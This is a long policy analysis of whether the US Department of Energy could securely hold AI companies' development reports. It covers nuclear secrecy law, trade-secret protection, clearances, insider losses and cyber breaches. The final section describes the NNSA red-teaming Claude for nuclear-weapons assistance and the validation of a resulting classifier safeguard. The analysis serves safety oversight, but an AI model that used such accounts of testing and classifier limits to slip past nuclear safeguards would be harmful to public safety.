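In June Warren denied a request to lift the injunction. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information. *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was constitutional, so the born-secret principle rests on one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

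The ruling is still relevant to AI because Morland combined scattered public facts into an explanation, which language models also do well. The case also shows that an injunction achieves little once several people have the same information. The magazine had sent DOE the article voluntarily, and ten days later a court temporarily barred it from publishing the parts DOE considered secret. An AI company might conclude from this that it is safer not to consult DOE before publishing.

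### What protects ordinary company secrets

Most of an AI development report would be neither Restricted Data nor national security information. Disclosure law would protect that material, beginning with the exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 1 covers information classified under the presidential order, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* explains. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, including Restricted Data. AI companies would rely most on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside.

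In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. DOE would therefore be wise to promise confidentiality in writing when it asks for a report. A company could not claim the exemption for figures it had already published, such as OpenAI's success rates for its research agents.

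Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. Under the Trade Secrets Act, however, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to block an unlawful release. Neither law prevents DOE from passing a report to another agency that has a lawful reason to see it.

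The Trade Secrets Act applies mainly to federal officers and employees. This limit matters more at DOE than elsewhere, because most of the people there who could understand a technical report work for the laboratories' contractors. A physicist employed by Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, would ordinarily fall outside the Act. Other rules would still apply, including the laboratory's contract with DOE, any non-disclosure agreement, and the general federal law against stealing trade secrets. But the theft law requires proof that the person meant to benefit somebody other than the owner, so it would not cover a careless remark at a conference, for which a federal employee might be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act.

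Companies that work with a laboratory can get better protection through a cooperative research and development agreement. Under federal law, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that the company brings to the project. The parties can also agree to keep new results confidential, ordinarily for up to five years, if those results would have counted as trade secrets had they come from the company. These agreements cover contractor-run laboratories, so they fill part of the gap. However, they are voluntary contracts for joint research, so a company required to file quarterly reports would not have one unless it separately agreed to work with the laboratory. Five years is probably long enough to protect a training method, given how fast the field moves, but it may be too short for a description of a weakness in a company's security.

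DOE would also have to mark and handle the reports according to government-wide rules. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) replaced each agency's own practices with a common system for sensitive information that is not classified, including proprietary business information. The system governs how staff store and share a document, but the document's legal protection comes from other laws. All these rules apply at the Commerce Department too.

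### The invented report under these laws

The hypothetical report described earlier had three items, and the law would treat them differently.

Item (a) stated that AI agents carried out 60 percent of the company's research tasks without a human reviewing the result. This is business information, which Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act should protect if the company keeps it private. An official would struggle to explain how releasing one percentage could damage national security. But a DOE analyst might combine the figures from several companies and conclude that one of them was close to automating its research. The government would have produced that analysis, and Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation that reveals something its separate parts do not. DOE might therefore have to store the analysis more securely than the reports it was based on.

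Item (b), the unpublished training method, is not Restricted Data, because it has nothing to do with weapons design or nuclear material. The method is commercially valuable business information, and it might be worth more to a rival government than many nuclear secrets. It is uncertain whether an official could classify DOE's copy as national security information. DOE could argue that the company produced the report for the government. The company could reply that the method was its own, and that the order defines "control" in terms of the agency that originated the information.

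Even if DOE won that argument, its staff would need clearances and a secure room to read about a method that the company's engineers discussed on ordinary laptops, and the company could still publish the method. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventions, but it works through patent applications, which a company doesn't file for a method it protects as a trade secret.

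Only item (c), the questions and answers from a test in which a model gave help relevant to nuclear weapons, might be Restricted Data. The Act makes no exception for text written by a machine, and Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources. DOE's rule supports the point about public sources, since it lets trained classifiers treat a combination of unclassified facts as secret. Much of what a model can explain about nuclear physics would still be unclassified, including the general effects of nuclear weapons and the basic theory of how plants produce nuclear material.

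DOE's rule applies to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data, so even before it filed anything, the company would have to protect the answers at the highest level of secrecy they might require until a qualified person reviewed them. A company without cleared staff and approved computers can't do that. DOE also couldn't tell the company's engineers which answers were right, because confirming them could reveal a secret. DOE permits give companies access to some kinds of Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations (1976) excludes information on weapons design.

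If the company ran the test itself, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would also have to decide personally whether the answers were Restricted Data. That might work for one magazine article, but it would be awkward for a quarterly report that could contain hundreds of answers. It would be easier for the NNSA to run or commission the test, as it did with Anthropic's Claude. The government would then have generated the material, and trained classifiers could sort it using their existing guides. The company could also put item (c) in a separate secret annex, so that people without clearances could read the rest of the report.

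The company would also have to worry about criminal liability. Sending the answers to DOE through a secure channel would not normally show intent to injure the United States or reason to expect injury. Sending them to an uncleared state official or outside evaluator would be riskier. Zhang and Henderson think a court might readily find that a developer had "reason to believe" its model's answers could cause harm, especially if the developer had publicly warned about nuclear risks. They read Judge Warren as inferring that *The Progressive* had such reason from the danger of the article itself. But officials had twice told the magazine that publication would harm the country, so the government had much better evidence than it would have against a company it had never warned. Still, a company's lawyers might advise it to write less about nuclear risks, which would leave the government with less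 candid reports.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights could themselves be Restricted Data if anyone who downloads them can extract nuclear secrets. When a company keeps the weights private, it can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for extractable nuclear secrets before release, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

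### Legal authority and working habits

DOE has substantial legal authority over item (c). The preamble to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) describes it as government-wide, so another agency that received nuclear answers would have to follow DOE's rules and ask DOE to settle doubtful cases. Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary of Energy can also subpoena a developer whose model may be disclosing nuclear secrets. No other candidate for holding the reports has that combination of powers.

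DOE cannot extend those powers to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* described how DOE wanted to return some weapons design information to the Restricted Data category after earlier officials had moved it to a less restrictive one. The law did not allow this, so DOE asked Congress for an amendment, and the current Act contains the power it wanted. Since DOE needed Congress's approval to reclassify even weapons design information, it could not declare a training algorithm to be Restricted Data on its own.

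For items (a) and (b), then, DOE's experience is in procedure. It has trained reviewers who decide what is secret, written guides that help them decide consistently, and a process for appeals. Its staff are used to separating out the secret parts of a document and withholding them from colleagues who have no need to know. This experience is valuable, and a new office at another agency would take years to acquire it. But it gives DOE no right to demand a report and no stronger grounds for keeping one from the public.

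Some of the procedure also rests on rules that DOE can change. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a measure from May, would have made a long list of regulations expire unless the department renewed them, including the rule on nuclear classification, with a first deadline of five years. DOE withdrew the measure in July after objections, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) noted that a parallel proposal remains open. The Atomic Energy Act would stay in force even if the classification rule expired.

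### Should AI have its own Restricted Data?

Congress could make a category of AI information secret as soon as it is produced. The closest to a detailed proposal is *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The article would restrict research into better ways of making frontier models, training methods that work on consumer hardware, alternatives to machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. A new international body would label each activity as controlled or banned. This goes further than the Restricted Data rules, which limit who may see a finding but do not by themselves forbid the research.

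The argument for a new category is that current law protects a dangerous method only while its owner wants to keep it secret. A company can sue a departing engineer who takes a method to a competitor, but no secrecy law would stop the company from publishing it. Export controls restrict some transfers of technology abroad, but they generally do not cover published research. An AI category would apply to everyone who had the information, including a start-up that had never dealt with the government.

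Nuclear history offers some support. Quist describes how American scientists in 1940 held back a paper indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of, so withholding that one paper may have made a large difference. But the American scientists withheld it voluntarily, six years before the Atomic Energy Act. They also arranged for journals to publish withheld papers later with the original dates, so that the authors would get credit. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a new law would mainly affect those who now choose to publish.

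Those people include university researchers and developers of open models, and the harm to them could be severe. In 1946 legislators could not separate basic nuclear science from its dangerous applications, and the problem is harder in AI. A technique that makes training more efficient may be a few lines of mathematics, equally useful for a frontier model and a medical scanner. A broad definition would leave researchers unsure whether they could discuss an idea until an official had reviewed it, while a narrow one would soon be out of date.

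Applying these laws to AI would also create difficulties for foreign staff. US security clearances are normally for citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies and universities come from other countries. If a new training method were secret from birth, a Canadian engineer who discovered it could lose access to their own notes. The Atomic Energy Act also limits what the government may share with allies. The provision on civil cooperation in the U.S. Code does not allow the government to share weapons design data at all. Similar limits on AI would make it harder for the United States to work with the British or European bodies that test the same models.

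A company might also have trouble using its own discoveries. KMS needed official approval to continue research it was paying for, and an AI company would presumably need a licence to build a product with a restricted method. Even then, it might not be able to sell the product freely, because customers who use a model learn something about how it works, and anyone who obtains the weights learns much more. Officials would have to decide for each method whether selling access to the model would reveal the secret.

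Secrecy can also make dangerous work less safe. The Manhattan Project allowed staff to know only what they needed for their own jobs. Quist writes that this delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge. AI researchers often learn about failures such as deceptive behaviour from one another's publications. If a law kept those findings inside each company, other developers would have to discover the same failures themselves.

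The courts might not uphold such a law. Judge Warren allowed the government to restrain *The Progressive* because he believed a mistake could lead to nuclear annihilation. To block a paper on training methods, the government would have to show that publication threatened direct and immediate harm of a similar kind. That would be difficult if the paper only described a way to speed up AI research, but it might be possible if the paper also explained how to build a weapon. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool even for nuclear risks. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets from public sources, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon.

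These drawbacks are hard to justify for a reporting system, because the government can keep its copy of a company's report safe without controlling everything anyone knows about training AI.

### What a new statute would have to add

A more modest law could protect the reports without making the research secret. It would need to require companies to file them, since the Atomic Energy Act gives DOE no general power to demand information about AI. It should also make the reports confidential whether or not an official classifies them. Congress can exempt them from FOIA through Exemption 3, but a statute passed since 2009 must cite that exemption. DOE would then not have to prove in each case that a company's figures were confidential commercial information.

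The law should apply the same criminal penalties to contractor staff as to federal employees. Under tax law, a contractor's employee who discloses a tax return without permission can already be guilty of the same felony as an employee of the Internal Revenue Service. This provision would be essential for DOE because most people who work at its laboratories are contractor employees.

Congress would also have to decide who else could see the reports and what they could do with them. A company will write more candidly about a failed safeguard if it knows whether the Justice Department or a rival's lawyers can obtain its report. The statute could let DOE warn other agencies about an urgent danger but require it to record every copy and forbid recipients from using the information for unrelated purposes. The statute should also set an end date for the protection, which could be later for security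 weaknesses than for usage figures. If a report is stolen, DOE should have to tell the company promptly.

Models' answers to nuclear questions need a separate procedure. The statute could give companies a secure way to submit these answers and set a deadline for DOE to reply. It could also protect employees from prosecution if they ran a test in good faith and reported it promptly. A few people at each company would need security clearances. Without them, DOE could tell the company that its model had a dangerous capability but could not explain what to fix.

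## How secure would the reports be at the Department?

A law can punish somebody who leaks a report, but preventing theft depends on the people, rooms and computers around it. Most of an AI development report would be unclassified, so DOE would ordinarily keep it on one of its business networks, which also carry email, contracts and personnel files. Outside hackers got into DOE's business networks in the major intrusions of recent years but, as far as DOE has disclosed, did not reach its classified networks. The best-known losses of classified material involved employees who already had access to it.

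### Cleared staff

DOE had over 13,000 federal employees in 2022, and its contractors employed more than 120,000 people, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), an audit of the department's defences against insider threats. DOE officials told the auditors that "a significant percentage" of these people held clearances for sensitive nuclear information, but the audit gives no exact count.

The cleared staff are concentrated in the weapons programme. NNSA accounted for about half of DOE's clearances and 65 percent of its Q clearances, according to the agency's *Personnel Security Program*, a web page from 2009 or earlier. Those proportions may have changed, but the open laboratories still have little need for clearances. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* describes the laboratory as an unclassified facility where only a limited number of staff must hold clearances.

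DOE grants its own two clearances, Q and L. ClearanceJobs (2018), a news site for people who work with secrets, equates Q with the Top Secret clearance used elsewhere in government and L with Secret. The match is not exact for nuclear information. Someone with an L clearance may see Secret national security information but only the lowest level of Restricted Data, and needs a Q for the rest. Whoever judged item (c) in the invented report, the model's answers about nuclear weapons, would probably need a Q clearance. Items (a) and (b), the usage figure and the training method, would require no clearance.

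An applicant for either clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators from outside DOE check the answers, and for a Q clearance they also interview people who know the applicant. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security* page explains that in NNSA cases the investigators then send the file to the agency's clearance office, which decides whether to grant the clearance. Clearance holders must keep reporting certain life events by set deadlines.

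The wait for a new security clearance has become much shorter. ClearanceJobs reported in early 2018 that a new Top Secret clearance took 385 days and a Secret one 177. By the second quarter of fiscal year 2023, it reported, the Top Secret wait was 109 days. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) reported that the final decision stage had become modestly faster, though Top Secret cases still took longer than Secret ones.

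A 109-day wait for a Q clearance would still be awkward for an office that received reports every 90 days, because an analyst who applied when one report arrived could be waiting when the next one came. The wait may shrink again. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that an official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most federal background investigations, said AI was cutting background checks from months to hours. The software makes many small decisions and passes the results to a person. DOE might benefit because it relies on outside investigators, but its own officials would still have to decide each case.

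DOE also has to withdraw access when people leave. More than 10,000 employees and contractors left between October 2015 and May 2018, about 2,000 of them with clearances. ClearanceJobs reported that DOE's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the department did not always cancel the clearances and access badges of people who had left. A former employee with a working badge would particularly worry an AI company, because laboratory scientists can go to work for its competitors.

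### Secure rooms and need-to-know

The Department of Energy grants clearances under its order *Personnel Security* (2022). For access to classified information, the presidential order on classification requires a clearance, a need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement.

The NNSA applies these rules on the Enterprise Secure Network, which links its headquarters, the weapons laboratories and the factories. The network carries Restricted Data on weapon designs and nuclear materials. NPR's *DOGE employees gain accounts on classified networks holding nuclear secrets* (2025) reported that staff can use it only from particular terminals in secure rooms, and normally need a Q clearance to have an account. Once logged in, they still cannot open most files, because access to each set of data depends on need-to-know. A second network, the Defense Department's SIPRNet, carries information up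 to the Secret level between the two departments.

NPR reported that in April 2025 two people with access to the networks saw user directories that listed two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Neither man appeared to have any experience with nuclear weapons or classified information. In February the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, had said that DOGE staff had no security clearances. DOE first called NPR's report false, then confirmed that the user accounts existed but said nobody had ever activated or used them.

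If DOE's second statement is right, the men saw nothing. Experts also told NPR that an account alone would not have given them access to the secret files. But DOE has not explained why the accounts were created. A company that sent DOE its training methods would want to know who could add a name to the access list under pressure from the White House. It might reasonably ask DOE to send it a copy of that list regularly.

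Classified storage at DOE is also becoming more connected. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud system with Amazon Web Services, the first it had authorized across its sites to process Secret Restricted Data. The system lets the laboratories and factories use shared tools. It could probably hold AI reports too, but a shared system depends more on correct permissions than a single computer in a locked room does. Amazon also develops AI models and has invested in Anthropic, so other AI companies would want assurance that Amazon's staff could not open their files.

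Federal standards require agencies to be able to monitor what users do on every classified network. GAO's 2023 audit found that DOE could not do this on all of its classified networks, and that officials did not know how many stand-alone ones the department had. The officials said they could respond if they learned of a problem on an unmonitored network by other means, but that would be little help against a careful insider.

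The audit also described DOE's Insider Threat Program as slow to improve. DOE set up the programme in 2014, and by 2023 it still had not met seven of the 26 federal standards. DOE had engaged NASA specialists to help, but they stopped their review in 2021 because DOE was making so little progress on their recommendations. DOE recorded about 250 insider incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were accidents, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system.

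In December 2024 DOE reorganized the programme with a new order that put the analysis centre under the programme's senior official and specified what contractors must do. By 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations and considered the other two, on tracking reviewers' findings and assessing resources, partially addressed. GAO closed several of the five because the new order assigns a duty, which is weaker evidence than a check that staff perform it. None of the seven dealt specifically with counting the stand-alone networks, so the closures do not show whether DOE has found them all.

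### Losses from classified systems

In the most famous case, Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the Los Alamos division that designs nuclear weapons, copied large codes for simulating weapons from the classified network to an unclassified one during the 1990s. He then put much of the material on portable tapes. Investigators found the copying while examining whether China had stolen the design of an American warhead. The laboratory fired Lee in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 offences.

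After Lee had spent nine months in jail, the government dropped all but one charge, and he pleaded guilty to the remaining one, mishandling national defence information. The judge apologized to him for the government's treatment of him. Prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China or anyone else. Lee said he had thrown away the missing tapes, and the FBI never found them, so nobody can be sure whether anyone else saw what was on them. DOE responded by briefly halting classified computing at the weapons laboratories and making it harder to move files from classified to unclassified machines.

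The affair also prompted a broader review by a panel of presidential intelligence advisers, led by the former senator Warren Rudman. Its June 1999 report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, described DOE as a dysfunctional bureaucracy that could not reform itself, with so many overlapping lines of authority that nobody was clearly responsible for security. The panel recommended moving the weapons work into a semi-autonomous agency or out of DOE altogether. Congress created the semi-autonomous agency, the NNSA, later that year.

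Within months of the NNSA's opening, Los Alamos lost track of two computer hard drives that held classified nuclear weapons information for an emergency team that would respond to a terrorist bomb. Staff found them missing from a vault in May 2000, as a wildfire approached, but the laboratory did not tell DOE for more than three weeks. The drives turned up in June behind a photocopier in a secure area. Investigators found no proof of spying and never publicly established who had moved the drives. DOE tightened its controls on vaults and on portable media that held large amounts of weapons data.

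Those controls did not prevent a similar loss in 2006. Police searching a trailer in Los Alamos for drugs found classified documents, some of them on a portable drive. A contractor's employee had taken them home from a job digitizing old files. The Energy Secretary removed the head of the NNSA a few months later, citing security failures.

In each of these cases, someone with authorized access, not a hacker, copied the material, carried it out or misplaced it. An unpublished training method would be easier to take than a weapons code, because a specialist might need only a few pages of notes or a good memory. A short list of readers would therefore protect item (b) better than a more secure building would. But DOE would have to watch those readers without repeating its treatment of Lee, which made some Asian American scientists wary of working at the laboratories. Many leading AI researchers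 were born in China, and the office would need people with their skills.

### Intrusions into business networks

Foreign hackers have had more success against DOE's unclassified systems. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network-management software, which thousands of organizations used. DOE was one of the federal victims. The department disconnected the vulnerable software and said the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected its essential national security work, including the NNSA's. The public does not know exactly what the intruders read. In 2021 President Biden ordered all civilian agencies to strengthen their computer security.

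In July 2025 hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft identified three Chinese groups that had been using such flaws since as early as 7 July (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). DOE's spokesman said in a statement carried by Cyber Daily that the attack began affecting the department, including the NNSA, on 18 July. He said that the effect was minimal because DOE mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, and that the department was restoring the small number of affected systems. A person with knowledge of the attack told Bloomberg Law that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised (*Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, 2025).

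That wording does not rule out an undetected loss. SharePoint is the sort of program an office might use to file quarterly reports from AI companies, so the intrusion is a better guide to the risk for items (a) and (b) than any incident on a weapons network.

In August 2026, the Justice Department disclosed another hacking campaign that targeted DOE. According to Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign*, the Justice Department said that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as QTFY ran two hacking platforms, and that hackers had used them against DOE, NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and others. The Justice Department seized three internet domains. Columbia Gorge News reported that it did not detail how far the hackers had got or what damage they had done, so the case does not show that DOE lost anything.

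SolarWinds and SharePoint were both commercial products, and DOE could not inspect every line of their code. At a conference in September 2026, James Wolff, the NNSA's chief information officer, complained about depending on commercial suppliers. He said that they should make safer tools and that it was "unacceptable" for customers to learn of a breach from the news (Wilkinson, 2026, *Nuclear agency's top IT official*). The NNSA had recently found a serious risk in one supplier that earlier checks had missed, and it was dropping that supplier. Wolff said that much of the rest of the government still depended on the same supplier, so the NNSA may vet its suppliers more closely than most agencies do, although it buys from the same market.

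Other agencies have also been breached. In November 2026 hackers got into an unclassified CIA system (Associated Press, *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says*, 2026). *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) also describes attacks on systems at the Treasury, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Days later hackers got into the Air Force's cloud, but classified systems were not affected, according to Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026). The SolarWinds attack also hit the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and in 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of its Secretary, Gina Raimondo. DOE has a poor record on business networks, but the reports would not obviously be safer elsewhere in the government.

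### The latest audits

The inspector general's recent findings mainly concern these unclassified systems. MeriTalk reported that at the end of the inspector general's review for fiscal year 2024, DOE had acted on 19 of 63 earlier cybersecurity recommendations, leaving 44 open. The DOE Office of Inspector General's evaluation, *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), credited the department, including the NNSA, with fixing some known weaknesses.

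The results for fiscal year 2025 were no better. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (March 2026) listed 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. It made 73 recommendations, and managers at two sites rejected nine of them. Some weaknesses arose because managers had not identified the risks of giving people inappropriate or unnecessary access to systems. That would be a serious fault in an office holding several companies' training methods, which almost nobody should be able to access.

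Two other reviews point to weak central control. In a December 2025 list of management challenges, the inspector general said that DOE lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), published by the DOE Office of Inspector General in May, summarized an audit by KPMG. The auditors found that DOE had no complete inventory of its information systems, had not fully set up a programme to monitor risk, and had outdated security terms in some contracts and policies. DOE agreed with all 11 recommendations.

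If DOE sent item (b) to a laboratory for advice, the laboratory would handle the method under whatever security rules its contract included. DOE would need to check the contract before sending the file.

The number of findings is weak evidence of how easily a hacker could reach any one computer, because the department has dozens of sites and the details of the weaknesses are not public. A new system for AI reports would not necessarily have the faults of an old accounting system. But DOE would need enough federal staff to supervise it, and the NNSA has been losing staff. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reported in October that the agency had lost more staff than it had recently gained, according to GAO, and had reduced its oversight of nuclear material security. If the NNSA cannot fully staff its supervision of plutonium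 and uranium, it may also struggle to take on AI reports.

### Which network would hold an AI report

By default, items (a) and (b) would go on a business network as controlled unclassified information. Staff could read them at their desks and email questions to the company, but the reports would have the same protection that failed in the SolarWinds and SharePoint breaches.

DOE could put the reports on a classified network instead, since such a network can also carry unclassified documents. This would defeat most attacks over the internet. However, every reader would need a clearance and access to a secure terminal. Someone would also have to check each file for classified information before it was moved back to an ordinary computer.

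A small, separate system would be a reasonable compromise. DOE could keep unclassified reports on a few computers in a locked room, with no connection to the internet or to the laboratories' networks, and admit only named readers. These could include AI researchers who have no clearance but have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Companies could deliver the reports on encrypted drives. The main weakness is that the system would be inconvenient, so analysts would be tempted to summarize a training method in an ordinary email. DOE staff have sent classified information over unclassified systems by accident.

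Item (c) would go on a classified system from the start, in the separate annex already suggested.

### Would the reports attract more attacks?

A critic might object that AI secrets should be kept away from the weapons laboratories, however good the security there. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out the basis for this worry. The article is about joint research, in which AI companies and laboratories share data, models and computers, and does not discuss a reporting office.

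The first concern CSIS raises is the attack surface, meaning all the places where an intruder could try to get in. Weapons systems run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, but much of the related research does not. Scientists prepare data and train AI models on less restricted systems and work with partners through the cloud. Each new partner adds accounts and connections, and some have weaker security than others. A hacker who could not break into a laboratory might steal the same data from a partner company. CSIS gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a Chinese group that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

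The second concern is escalation. If a foreign intelligence service broke into a laboratory's computers to steal an AI training method, American officials would see intruders on systems close to the nuclear weapons programme without knowing their aim. The officials might conclude that the intruders were studying the weapons, perhaps to prepare an attack on them, and respond much more forcefully than they would to commercial theft. CSIS notes that the greater risk of retaliation could also deter some spies.

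Recent events suggest that officials do not usually react this way. Hackers got into the NNSA while Chinese groups were exploiting the SharePoint flaw, and the United States did not publicly treat the intrusion as a nuclear provocation. It responded to the QTFY campaign by seizing web domains, a month before President Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington. However, neither attack is known to have reached a classified network, and officials might react differently if one did, especially during a crisis.

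The attack-surface argument is also weaker for reports than for joint research, because a company that files a document every 90 days does not need an account on a laboratory's computers. DOE could keep the reports at headquarters or in a separate building, so a thief looking for them would have no reason to enter a weapons network. The risk would grow if DOE stored the reports on the Enterprise Secure Network for safety, because an intruder seeking AI secrets would then have to attack the system that carries weapon designs.

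The usual reply to both concerns is that spies and hackers already target AI companies' secrets, so keeping the reports from DOE would not protect the information the companies still hold. CSIS itself cites FBI warnings that China and other states are targeting American AI companies, and reports that intruders have breached OpenAI's internal systems in search of details about its models.

That reply is correct, but an extra copy still adds some risk, and it matters more as the company's own security improves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spy has a 20 percent chance each year of stealing a method from the company and an independent 5 percent chance of stealing it from DOE. The chance of at least one theft is 24 percent, so DOE's copy adds only four points. If the company cuts its own risk to 2 percent, the total falls to about 7 percent, and most of that comes from DOE's copy.

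DOE would also hold reports from several companies, so one successful theft could expose all of their methods. The Department could limit the damage by storing each company's reports separately, or by reading the most sensitive details at the company and keeping only its own conclusions.

### The cost of a classified file

The safest storage would also exclude many of the people who understand the reports best. Most AI engineers, and most of the academics and outside evaluators who study AI risk, have no security clearance, and the foreign citizens among them ordinarily could not get one.

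Suppose a DOE analyst suspects that item (a), the 60 percent of research tasks that no human reviewed, consists mostly of trivial jobs. If the analysis is unclassified, the analyst can call the engineer who compiled the figure and settle the question in minutes. If it is classified, the company must find someone with a clearance to travel to a secure room, and that person cannot tell the engineer afterwards what DOE got wrong. The company could still discuss its own figures freely, but it could not see or correct the conclusions that officials drew from them.

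A company could ask DOE to clear a few of its staff, and NPR notes that DOE can speed up a Q clearance in some cases. To keep classified documents on its own premises, the company would also need a facility clearance, which is the government's approval of the organization itself. DOE's order *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024) covers these approvals and the checks for foreign ownership, control or influence that go with them. Those checks could be slow for AI companies that have taken money from foreign state funds.

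Those drawbacks are worth accepting for test answers on nuclear topics, which few people should see anyway, and perhaps for an analysis that compares how close several companies are to automating their research. For a training method or a usage figure, the separate unclassified system would keep out most hackers and still let DOE consult uncleared specialists. It would work only if staff who are used to guarding weapon designs took the same care with unclassified documents.

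## Could the laboratories understand and test what they received?

DOE's laboratories are better qualified than any AI company on nuclear questions, but they are weaker on the rest of a report on AI development. Although they have large computers, some good AI researchers and thousands of staff who use commercial models, they have not trained a leading language model or run a company in which AI agents do much of the research.

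### Testing Claude for nuclear risks

The best evidence of relevant skill is the NNSA's work with Anthropic. In April 2024 the agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Claude ran in a top secret Amazon Web Services cloud that DOE already used, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article. So the laboratories did not have to install the model on their own machines.

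The pilot was due to run until February 2025, and the NNSA moved on to a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, during that time. Anthropic reasonably kept the findings secret because they were sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests were or how much nuclear information Claude had.

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard together. In August 2025, Anthropic announced the resulting classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

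The NNSA used what its testers had learned to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they turned it into a classifier. Checking the classifier was harder, because the NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

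In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since all the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300 prompts, so the harmless ones probably numbered about 80. With a sample that small, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have had about a 45 percent chance of getting all 80 right. Real users rarely ask how to build a bomb, so an error rate of 1 percent among them could produce more false alarms than correct flags.

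Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled them harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. Anthropic has not published an error rate for real conversations.

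Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. Khlaaf argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect (AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*). This is a fair reason to doubt how much the classifier reduces the risk, but a model might piece secrets together from public facts, as Howard Morland did. The NNSA's testers were in a position to find out whether Claude could do this, but their answer is not public.

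The NNSA has since made such testing a standing capability. The U.S. Department of Energy says in its AI strategy that the NNSA's red team studies how a model could help a terrorist group or a country with an early weapons programme. The NNSA is also developing its own models for detecting the spread of nuclear weapons, partly to help assess the risks of companies' models. Anthropic offered to share the classifier's design with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

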